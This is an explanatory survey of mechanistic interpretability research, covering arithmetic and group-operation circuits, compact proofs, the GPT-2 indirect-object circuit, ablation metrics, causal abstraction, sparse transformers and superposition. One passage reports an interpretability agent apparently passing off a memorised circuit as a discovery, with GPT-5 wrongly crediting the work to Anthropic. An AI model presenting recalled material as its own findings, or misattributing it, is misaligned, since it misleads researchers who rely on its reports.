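Zhong and colleagues saw this. In the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores. The Clock formula explained about 75%, which could have seemed good to someone who hadn't tried another formula. The constant-attention network answered 32.8% of questions correctly with only one of its circles left. With three, it answered 91.4% correctly, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. The standard network answered 100% correctly with three.

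When Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the strength of attention, one-layer networks switched quite sharply from one algorithm to the other. Many networks used neither, and the two explanations cover only a minority of the networks they trained. About a third of the one-layer networks passed their strict test for circular embeddings, compared with 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or looping curves in three dimensions, which they left for later work.

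*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) disputes that Clock and Pizza are really different, arguing that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem says that you can identify a number from its remainders on division by several suitable smaller numbers. A neuron with frequency 15 and modulus 59 responds strongly about every 59/15 ≈ 3.9 numbers, so its response is something like a remainder on division by 4. Groups of neurons with other frequencies give other near-remainders, and together these identify the answer. The paper acknowledges that the two kinds of network differ at a lower level. In Marr's terms, they may be two algorithms or two implementations of one, and the measurements are compatible with either description.

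A large model may do arithmetic in yet another way. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta. To find the month six months after August, the model reuses a base-10 addition mechanism that also handles weekdays and ordinary sums, rather than a separate twelve-month clock. Researchers learned from the small networks what an arithmetic circuit can look like, but they could not have inferred Llama's circuit from them.

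### Three accounts of how a network combines shuffles

Clock and Pizza are explanations of different networks. Two teams also published incompatible explanations of the same kind of network, which is a worse problem.

The task generalises modular addition. Five cards in five slots can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing one rearrangement after another always amounts to a single rearrangement. These rearrangements form a group called $S_5$, and the numbers modulo 113 under addition form another group. The network receives two elements of the group, passes them through one layer of neurons, and has to output their combination.

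Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained such networks with representation theory, which assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each element $a$ of a group. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined element, so $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. In their account the network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and scores each candidate $c$ by the trace of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$. The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and here it is largest when $c = ab$. For addition modulo 113 the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues is a special case.

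Chughtai and colleagues' main $S_5$ network used two of the group's basic representations. One records only whether a rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps, and the other, the "standard" representation, uses 4 × 4 matrices. Predictions from these two accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and substituting them for the real scores reduced the loss by 70%. The researchers could also recover the product matrix almost exactly from the neurons' activations. They found the same algorithm in networks trained on seven different groups. But networks that differed only in their random starting weights often learned different representations, so the researchers could not have inferred which representations one network used from a detailed analysis of another.

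Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the $S_5$ experiment and came to a different conclusion. In their account, neurons test where individual cards go. Suppose a neuron tests whether the card in slot 1 ends up in slot 5. The first rearrangement sends that card to some slot $m$ and contributes that slot's number to the neuron. The five slots have the numbers −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, in some order. The second rearrangement sends the card in some slot $n$ to slot 5 and contributes the negative of slot $n$'s number. The contributions cancel exactly when $m = n$, which is when the card from slot 1 ends up in slot 5. Twenty-five tests of this kind, one for each pair of starting and ending slots, are enough to identify the combined rearrangement. The cosets in the title are the sets of rearrangements that send the card in slot 1 to a given slot.

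More than 99% of the neurons in Stander and colleagues' networks showed at least some of this pattern, and most showed it very strongly. They also tested it by intervention. Flipping the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while flipping both left it at 100%, as expected if the network relies on cancellation. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the trivial odd-or-even case, and they argued that a network counting shared cosets would also produce the high correlations Chughtai and colleagues reported. Nanda, who co-wrote the paper they were criticising, had told them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]".

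Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that each side had identified part of the structure. The structure is easiest to picture with four cards, where the relevant matrices rotate and reflect a tetrahedron in ordinary space, so that its corners change places as the cards do. With five cards, five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space change places in the same way. Wu and colleagues found that the neurons' weights come from these points.

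This explains why Chughtai and colleagues found a representation in every neuron. It also explains the cosets, because rearrangements that send a corner to the same place have the same effect on a neuron's input. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input weights have both earlier properties exactly when they have this new form. They also solved a puzzle from the first paper, which was why networks learn one of the two representations of $S_5$ with 4 × 4 matrices far more often than the other. A circuit needs a neuron for every pair of points. The smallest suitable set has 5 points for the common representation and 10 for the rare one, so their circuits need at least 25 and 100 neurons respectively.

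They also warned about interventions. They ran Stander and colleagues' tests on a network where the coset explanation could not be true, and the results changed in the same direction as before. Passing the tests was therefore only weak evidence for that explanation in this case.

### Grading an explanation by the proof it allows

Wu and colleagues backed their account with a different kind of test, from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* by Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024). Jason Gross came to this work from software verification, where he had been on a team that verified encryption code used for secure web connections, according to the AXRP podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025).

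You can prove how accurate a small network is by running it on every input. This proof is exact, but it is very long and doesn't explain how the network works. If you understand the network, you should be able to skip most of the inputs. You might know, for example, that the order of the items in an input hardly matters, or that one part of the network does almost nothing. A good explanation should therefore give a short proof that guarantees an accuracy close to the true one. The proof has to allow for the worst case wherever the explanation leaves something open, so the guarantee still holds if the explanation is wrong, though it may be weak.

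Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small attention-only networks that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks do it by paying much more attention to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. There are about 16.8 million inputs. The researchers measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it:

| How the proof works | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed (average) |
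|---|---|---|
| Runs every input | $2^{47}$ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Checks only inputs with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Also uses what they knew about attention and copying | $2^{21}$ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without one algebraic trick | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Shortening the proof by another factor of sixteen lowers the guarantee by another 25 points, because the explanation is only approximately true and the proof has to assume the worst about how the network differs from it. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was tighter for networks that fitted the explanation better, as a measure of faithfulness should be. However, the last row shows that leaving out a trick for bounding sums halves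 the guarantee, so a low figure can reflect the skill of whoever wrote the proof.

To compare the rival accounts of the $S_5$ networks, Wu and colleagues trained 100 of them. For each explanation, they built an idealised network that follows it exactly and bounded how far the real network could differ from it, which gave a minimum accuracy for the real network. With the coset explanation, this minimum was 0% for every network. With their own, it averaged 50.4% and took 0.75 seconds to check, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. They got no useful minimum from the matrix account either, because Chughtai and colleagues hadn't said how ReLU neurons multiply matrices.

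The guarantee averaged 50.4% because it was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the others. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of these networks departed from their explanation, for instance by lacking some of the neurons it requires. They hadn't realised that their understanding was incomplete until the proofs failed. This counts strongly in the method's favour, because all 100 networks had the features that the two earlier teams described.

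A guarantee of 0% doesn't show that an explanation is false, though. The coset account contains true and useful observations, and Wu and colleagues concede that they may have been too pessimistic when they turned it into a proof. Ayonrinde and Jaburi open their paper on explanatory virtues with this dispute. Their paper gives compact proofs high grades, and Jaburi also co-wrote the $S_5$ proofs.

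The method has been hard to apply to larger networks, partly because of noise. Each part of a network differs slightly from its idealised version. These differences mostly don't build up in practice, but a proof has to allow for the possibility that they do, and the worst-case error grows quickly as parts feed into one another. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, their bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why errors don't accumulate, and suggest settling for estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case proofs.

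The other obstacle is the labour of writing the proofs, which researchers have so far done by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which applies the idea to a relative of the sparse autoencoder whose features are shared across layers, identifies this difficulty as the key bottleneck. AI systems that are good at mathematics may well help with writing proofs, but they won't supply a precise statement of what to prove, which is easy to give for "picks the largest number" but not for "doesn't deceive its users".

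### How much mathematics came first

All of these researchers used mathematics that was decades or centuries old, but not all of them started from it. Nanda and colleagues started when Tom Lieberum, one of the team, noticed the regular rise and fall inside a small network, which made Fourier analysis the obvious tool to try next. They also had some theory of transformers to work with, because they drew heavily on an existing framework for describing what attention heads do.

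Chughtai and colleagues started with the theory. They trace their project to a conversation at a party with Joe Benton and Sam Marks, who saw the link between representation theory and $S_5$. Marks also contributed the core idea of the algorithm. They then looked for the algorithm in the weights and found considerable evidence for it. Stander and colleagues knew the same mathematics and had noticed the same representations, but they arrived at cosets by studying activations until they noticed that one neuron's values formed a few tight clusters. They then needed group theory again to check each neuron against all 156 subgroups of $S_5$.

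The theory was therefore indispensable, but it also made a partly wrong explanation look finished. It was a theory of the task, with very little about neural networks. Theories of how networks learn these algorithms mostly came later, and researchers did not need them to find the circles or the cosets. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) analyses how representations emerge during training, and *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies the same question in two-layer networks trained on every possible pair. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) aims to compute where training will end up before it starts, using only the group's multiplication table and the way the group acts on the inputs.

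The lack of an agreed standard did more harm. Both teams ran ablations and had impressive numbers, but they hadn't agreed beforehand on a test that could settle which of them was right. A strict standard might also have done harm. If reviewers in 2023 had required a compact proof, they would have had to reject the coset explanation, which Wu and colleagues built on a year later, because its guaranteed accuracy was 0%.

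## A circuit in GPT-2 and the tests of whether it is the right one

Researchers could run the arithmetic networks on every possible input, but they can't do that with a model that takes ordinary English, so explanations of such a model need other tests. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had to devise some for *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which they tried to explain how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, picks the next word of unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...".

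Here it should pick "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 such sentences from 15 templates, and GPT-2 scored the right name above the other name 99.3% of the time. This measure counts an answer as right even if some third word scored higher, which may be why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of the model's mistakes on this task, reports an accuracy of only 79.7%. Wang and colleagues mainly measured the gap between the two names' scores, called the logit difference. It averaged 3.56, which would make "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

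### How GPT-2 picks the name

A simple way to do the task is to list the names, cross out the one that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads carry out these steps.

They found the heads by working backwards from the output, using a technique they named path patching. They replaced one head's output with what it produces on a sentence with three unrelated names, and let the change reach only one chosen destination. If Mary's lead shrank a lot, the head mattered to that destination. After finding the heads that affect the output directly, they looked for the heads that affect those, and so on.

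In the order of the sentence, the circuit starts at "went", where two *previous token heads* copy information about the "John" just before it. At the second "John", three *duplicate token heads* attend back to the first "John" and pass on its position. Four *induction heads* do the same job in a different way. Normally, if "A B" appeared earlier and the text has reached "A" again, an induction head attends to "B" and makes "B" more likely. Here they attend to "went", which followed the first "John", and the model uses their output as a sign that "John" is a repeat.

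Four *S-inhibition heads* (S is for "subject", here John) pick up this information at "to", where the model makes its prediction, and turn the next heads' attention away from "John". Three *name mover heads* then attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two *negative name mover heads* lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps because training penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. The last eight are *backup name mover heads*, which normally contribute little.

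Wang and colleagues checked several of these roles separately. They calculated what each name mover would output if it attended to only one name, and that name was among the five top-scoring tokens over 95% of the time. For an average head, the figure was below 20%. They also found that the S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and the position where it first appeared. When they fed in a signal with the right name and the wrong position, Mary's average lead of 3.55 became a deficit of 0.99. When the position was right and the names were swapped, the lead fell only to 1.77. So the model relies mostly on the position, which you would not guess from the three-step description.

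The circuit leaves out the blocks of neurons between the attention layers. Removing any one of these blocks except the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together destroyed the model's ability to do the task. Wang and colleagues left the reason for later work.

### Backup heads and three criteria

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads unexpectedly. To check that they hadn't missed any name movers, they ablated all three at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. The backup heads had started to copy "Mary" to the output, and the negative name movers now suppressed it less. This is self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate for an ablated part. Wang and colleagues suspect that it comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they didn't test this.

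Self-repair makes ablations hard to interpret. The name movers do most of the copying when the model runs normally, but the 5% drop from ablating them makes them look unimportant. Anyone who tries to remove a harmful behaviour by deleting the part responsible could run into the same problem.

It also means that a circuit can do the task well and still be a poor account of the model. Wang and colleagues therefore judged their circuit by three criteria. Let $F(M)$ be the whole model's average logit difference, and $F(C)$ the average when only the heads in circuit $C$ work normally. They ablated every other head by replacing its output with its average over sentences that use the same template but three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name plays which role but keeps the grammar.

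*Faithfulness* requires $|F(M) - F(C)|$ to be small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

*Completeness* requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when the same heads are missing from both. For every set of heads $K$ in the circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $\setminus K$ means "without the heads in $K$". Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms for a task, and a researcher finds only one. That one is perfectly faithful. But if you remove it from the model, the model still works, whereas the researcher's circuit is now empty.

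*Minimality* requires that removing any head from the circuit changes the result, at least when certain other heads have also been removed. All 26 heads passed, though removing some of them changed the result by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

The circuit did worst on completeness. It did well when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found one that left a gap of 3.09 between the circuit and the full model. That is nearly as large as the model's whole lead, so something outside the circuit must matter a great deal once those heads are gone.

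The criteria were still useful. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit with half as many heads and no backup or negative name movers. It came within 0.1 of the full model's score, closer than their own circuit, so it would have looked better if judged on faithfulness alone. Removing random sets of heads quickly showed that it was incomplete. Wang and colleagues learned why faithfulness wasn't enough by finding the backup heads, so here the standards followed from the findings, which counts against the claim that standards must come first. They did start with some theory of networks, because earlier researchers had described induction heads and how attention heads work together.

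Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design inputs that would mislead the model. If GPT-2 finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%. This is some evidence of what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call fruitfulness, though Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found such inputs without the circuit.

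### What an ablation score measures

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how much the 87% depends on how Wang and colleagues ablated the rest of the model. They compared seven published studies and found that no two used the same method. Researchers may ablate whole heads or only particular connections between heads. They may substitute zeros, an average or a value from another prompt, either at every word or only at some.

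Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating heads. Miller and colleagues ablated connections at the positions the circuit specifies, which is the closest test of the original hypothesis. The median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit's output put "Mary" further ahead of "John" than the whole model's did. Ablating at every word lowered the scores, and substituting values from another prompt generally did too. Some results fell below 0%, meaning that the circuit gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary".

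Scores also varied enormously between sentences under the original method. A few reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model barely prefers either name. The 87% average therefore doesn't show that the circuit does far too well on some sentences and far too badly on others.

The choice of replacement activation matters, for example, in a tiny transformer that reports what proportion of the letters so far are "x". A compiler wrote its weights, so researchers know exactly how it works. One connection carries only information about each letter's position. Replacing its activation with zeros destroys this information, and the model fails. Replacing it with the activation from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether working out positions is part of the task.

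Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation helps define the question being asked. With GPT-2, replacing activations with zeros is appropriate if you want to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. Replacing them with averages is better if you assume a name comes next and want to know how the model chooses which one. This is a reasonable defense of faithfulness scores, but it means that the 87% depends on the ablation as well as the circuit.

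The choice of ablation also matters for programs that search for circuits automatically. Researchers often grade these programs by comparing their output with a circuit that people have already found, which can be unfair if the people used a different ablation. Because this circuit is so famous, an AI agent that appears to discover it may simply have memorised it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an account of the circuit by GPT-5, which lists "canonical heads" from the literature and wrongly credits the work to Anthropic.

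Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, is a stricter test. A researcher replaces each activation with one from a different input, chosen so that the swap should make no difference if the explanation is right. For example, if the S-inhibition heads pass on only the repeated name and its position, a researcher should be able to replace their output with their output on any other sentence that repeats the same name in the same place. The full method treats every path through the network separately, which is often impractical. In GPT-2 small, a path can go through any of 12 heads or bypass them at each of 12 layers, so there are $13^{12}$ paths, or about 23 trillion, even without counting those through the blocks of neurons.

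### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even if everyone agreed on a test, several explanations might pass it. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can determine it uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable.

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are many ways to do this, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or checking separately for "A without B" and "B without A". The network was small enough that they could test every possible circuit, and 85 of them reproduced its behaviour perfectly. They then listed the ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent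 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that responded to interventions as each algorithm's steps should. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

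These counts overstate the problem. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in different neurons as two explanations, and perfect circuits can contain connections they don't need. A minimality test would rule out some of these circuits, although choosing the simplest still left more than one. XOR also has very little behaviour for an explanation to match. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A language model has far more behaviour to match, which may reduce the number further, but nobody has shown that only one explanation remains.

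Perhaps an explanation doesn't need to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics treat different quantities as basic but make identical predictions. If you only want to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets you do so is enough. The results are much harder to reconcile with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that a network contains a single ur-explanation for researchers to extract.

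### Causal abstraction and the trouble with powerful maps

Méloux and colleagues used ideas from causal abstraction, a formal account of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm, to match an algorithm's steps to neurons. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes this account as a common language for the field that would keep researchers from telling "just-so" stories about models.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a puzzle that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The task is to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation within each pair. The answer is yes for AA BB, where both pairs match, and for AB CD, where neither does. It is no for AA BC, where only the left pair matches. An obvious algorithm computes two intermediate variables, "the left pair matches" and "the right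 pair matches", and compares them.

Suppose a network encodes the objects as numbers, and two of its neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ for the left pair. Both are zero if the objects match, and exactly one is positive if they don't, so these neurons seem to correspond to the variable "the left pair matches". To test this, we can run the network on AA BC, where the answer is no, and replace the two neurons' values with those from an input that starts with AB. If the network follows the algorithm, it should now treat neither pair as matching and change its answer to yes. Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention.

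In general, let $\tau$ be a map that translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and let $\omega$ translate interventions in the same way. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(N_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(A_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers, where $N_i$ is the network after the intervention and $A_{\omega(i)}$ is the algorithm after the corresponding one. You should get the same result whether you intervene on the network and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm. In practice researchers report the share of swaps for which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses this measure in its study of base-10 addition in Llama.

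Trained networks are rarely as tidy as this example. In one trained on the matching puzzle, researchers found no group of neurons for either variable. They found both after rotating the space of activations, which lets a direction across many neurons represent a variable. Distributed alignment search learns a suitable rotation from examples without changing the network.

A rotation is a simple map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input, and that each layer can be set to produce any given output. A sufficiently complicated map can then recover the original inputs from the activations and set new activations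 that make the network give whatever answer the algorithm requires. Passing the test with such a map therefore shows nothing about how the network does the task.

Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this on the indirect-object task with Pythia, a family of open language models. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names followed the pattern "A and B … A gave to B" or "A and B … B gave to A". A complicated learned map scored close to 100% throughout training of a 410-million-parameter model, even before the model began to learn the task around step 3,000. It also scored 100% on networks with random weights. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained.

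Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem, and even accept that the network implements all these algorithms, because the map does let you control the network as the algorithm predicts. But they argue that a claim of this sort can be true without explaining anything. An explanation should help researchers predict what a model will do in cases they haven't tried. Sutter and colleagues' own results support this reply. The complicated map failed when they trained it on one set of names and tested it on another. Geiger and colleagues cite other work in which variables located with linear maps did help predict whether a model would handle changes to a task, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

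This is a good answer, but it implies that causal abstraction isn't enough. Researchers also have to decide which maps to allow, and that depends on how networks represent things. This dependence is the best argument so far for needing a theory of networks first, although testing maps on new inputs can partly replace one. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps but admit that they can't formally justify the preference.

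Researchers are still working on the missing conditions. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) studies when learned groups of coordinates correspond to separate concepts under intervention. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats an interpretation of a circuit as a causal abstraction. It notes that every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, so a useful definition must also require some simplification.

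### Training models to have simple circuits

Researchers can also train a model to have readable circuits, rather than look for them in an ordinary model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI reported doing this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). The lead author, Leo Gao, also argues for ambitious interpretability.

In an ordinary transformer, nearly every neuron connects to every number in the residual stream. Gao and colleagues removed most of these connections by setting all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero after each training step. They gradually lowered the number of weights they kept, and in the sparsest models only about one in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections, a model is less able to spread one concept over many neurons.

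They trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that still reached a target loss of 0.15 when they ablated everything else. That loss corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

This ablation is stricter than the one Wang and colleagues used. Their averages came from sentences with the same template, so the ablated heads still supplied whatever those sentences had in common. Gao and colleagues averaged over the whole training distribution, which removes that shared information. They also worked with single neurons and channels instead of whole heads, and included the blocks of neurons that Wang and colleagues had left intact. When they instead deleted the circuit and kept the rest of the model, performance collapsed.

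The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar training loss. One of them closes a quoted string in Python, which has to end with the same kind of quotation mark it began with. It has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

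Gao and colleagues tested riskier predictions, based on a circuit for closing nested lists. The circuit estimates how deeply nested a list is by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The complete model did make these mistakes. They could also cause mistakes by putting a stray open bracket in a comment. This is better evidence than the sentences that led GPT-2 to make mistakes, because the prediction depends on the specific calculation the circuit performs.

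Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They don't regard their ablation test as final either, and say that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

The larger limitation is that a clear circuit in one of these new sparse models doesn't explain GPT-2, or any model people use. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable systems.

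Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. When they changed a sparse model's representation of the quote type and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. The ordinary model had only four layers, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. They hope eventually to train bridged sparse models on narrow behaviours such as deception, and to use the circuits as evidence about whether a more capable model is safe.

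## Superposition, a theory that shaped the field before it was well tested

For years, most researchers thought they couldn't read an ordinary network one neuron at a time, largely because of the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons. If they could, they would have much less reason to train sparse models. The hypothesis set much of the field's agenda after 2022. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the original evidence for it, some of which he had helped to find.

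### Cats, cars and dogs

The evidence came from InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier that early interpretability researchers used as a standard test case. One of its neurons, 4e:55, responded strongly to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, and became the best-known example of a polysemantic neuron. Lee Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, traces the discovery of such neurons in deep networks to Nguyen and colleagues in 2016, and credits Chris Olah with first stressing, in 2018, how much trouble they caused. Learning that a neuron means "cat or car" doesn't help much if you want to explain a network by saying what each neuron does. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer.

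In 2019 Olah and Cammarata found what looked like an explanation in InceptionV1. The network had a feature for cars, which seemed to spread in the next layer into a set of neurons that detected dogs. They thought the network was storing the car feature in a particular combination of dog neurons, and that later neurons could recover it by detecting that combination. *Zoom In* (2020), an essay they wrote with colleagues, presented the circuit as a case of superposition. It was the only case in the essay, and Cammarata says it is the only one he ever saw.

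### Five features in two dimensions

A network can store more features than it has neurons. Suppose it has only two numbers to record which of five features are present. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, with the directions 72° apart. To record the features that are present, it starts at the origin and moves one unit in each of their directions. To read a feature back, it measures how far the final point lies along that feature's direction.

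If only feature 1 is present, the reading is 1 for feature 1, cos 72° ≈ 0.31 for its two neighbours, and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 for the other two. The network can get rid of the false readings by subtracting 0.31 and replacing negative results with zero, so the final reading for feature $j$ is

$$r_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i \text{ present}} \cos\big(72^\circ (i-j)\big) - 0.31\Big).$$

This works well for some inputs and very badly for others:

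| Features present | Reading for 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the network's output misses both features that are present and includes one that isn't. Such errors matter less when features seldom coincide, so superposition is worthwhile only for rare features. If each feature is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide on only about one input in a thousand, and storing three extra features is worth the occasional error. If each is present half the time, two or more coincide on 81% of inputs and the scheme is useless.

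If the two numbers are the activations of two neurons, neither neuron stands for a single feature, so both will look polysemantic. Real networks have thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for far more directions that are nearly perpendicular and so interfere very little.

Elhage and colleagues studied this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by training tiny networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. When the features were rare enough, the networks stored more of them than they had dimensions, in arrangements like the one above. They stored common features only if each could have its own dimension, and dropped the rest.

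*Toy Models of Superposition* showed that networks can use superposition and that training can lead them to it, but not that superposition was why neuron 4e:55 responded to cats and cars. In the toy networks, the researchers had chosen the features, made them rare and forced them through a bottleneck. Nobody has a list of the features in a real image classifier, so nobody could check whether the same conditions held there.

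### Why researchers thought they had to untangle networks first

The superposition hypothesis implied that researchers had to separate a network's features before they could study anything else. If a network puts unrelated features in the same neuron only because they rarely interfere, many other combinations would have worked about as well, so knowing which features share a neuron tells you almost nothing about how the network works.

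*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argues that the first step in mechanistic interpretability is to find the right components to analyse, and that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". The researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders and studied the resulting features instead of neurons.

Two measurements from 2023 seemed to support them. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median neuron of a one-layer language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found that about 1.7% of a model's neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. But poor tools for describing neurons would also produce low scores like these, even if the neurons were perfectly orderly.

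### Cammarata's second look at the image models

Cammarata now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. He presents his essay as informal and its thesis as a working hypothesis. He begins with the two famous examples.

In the early work, researchers often interpreted a neuron by synthesising an image that activated it as strongly as possible. Leiphone (2026), in *推翻一切！* ("Overturning everything!"), a Chinese trade-press report on the essay, explains that this method tends to add whiskers and fur because so many training images show cats and dogs. Cammarata's team kept the synthetic images closer to the way real images activate the neuron, and also looked at what suppressed it most. Neuron 4e:55 then appeared to detect V shapes. Fox faces, flames, the pointed fronts of cars and V-shaped jets from a fireboat activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

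Almost any two pictures have something in common, so a new label that covers both cats and cars isn't convincing by itself. This label is more convincing because it also fits things that nobody had in mind when they called the neuron polysemantic, such as flames and wheels.

According to Leiphone, the "dog" neurons respond to symmetrical things that face the camera. A car seen from the front fits that description, so there is an ordinary reason for these neurons to receive the car signal. Cammarata also reports that no later neuron recovers the car signal from that combination. This is stronger evidence against the original interpretation than the new label is, because storing the signal would serve no purpose if nothing retrieved it. He knows of no second published circuit of the kind that *Zoom In* described.

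He then retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. With the same size and training data, the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. Having too few neurons therefore didn't make hard-to-interpret neurons inevitable. But this result doesn't show what the neurons in the original network were doing. To find out, Cammarata retrained the original design and followed its least interpretable neurons during training. He found that they had come to respond to a wider range of related features, in ways that made sense.

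Superposition also predicts that a network with less room should combine more unrelated features in the same neurons. Cammarata trained versions of the improved model across a 300-fold range of sizes and didn't see this. In smaller models, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, and in larger ones it divided into neurons for particular cars. Leiphone describes a harsher test, in which the team cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable, and one had merged ten detectors for curves at different angles.

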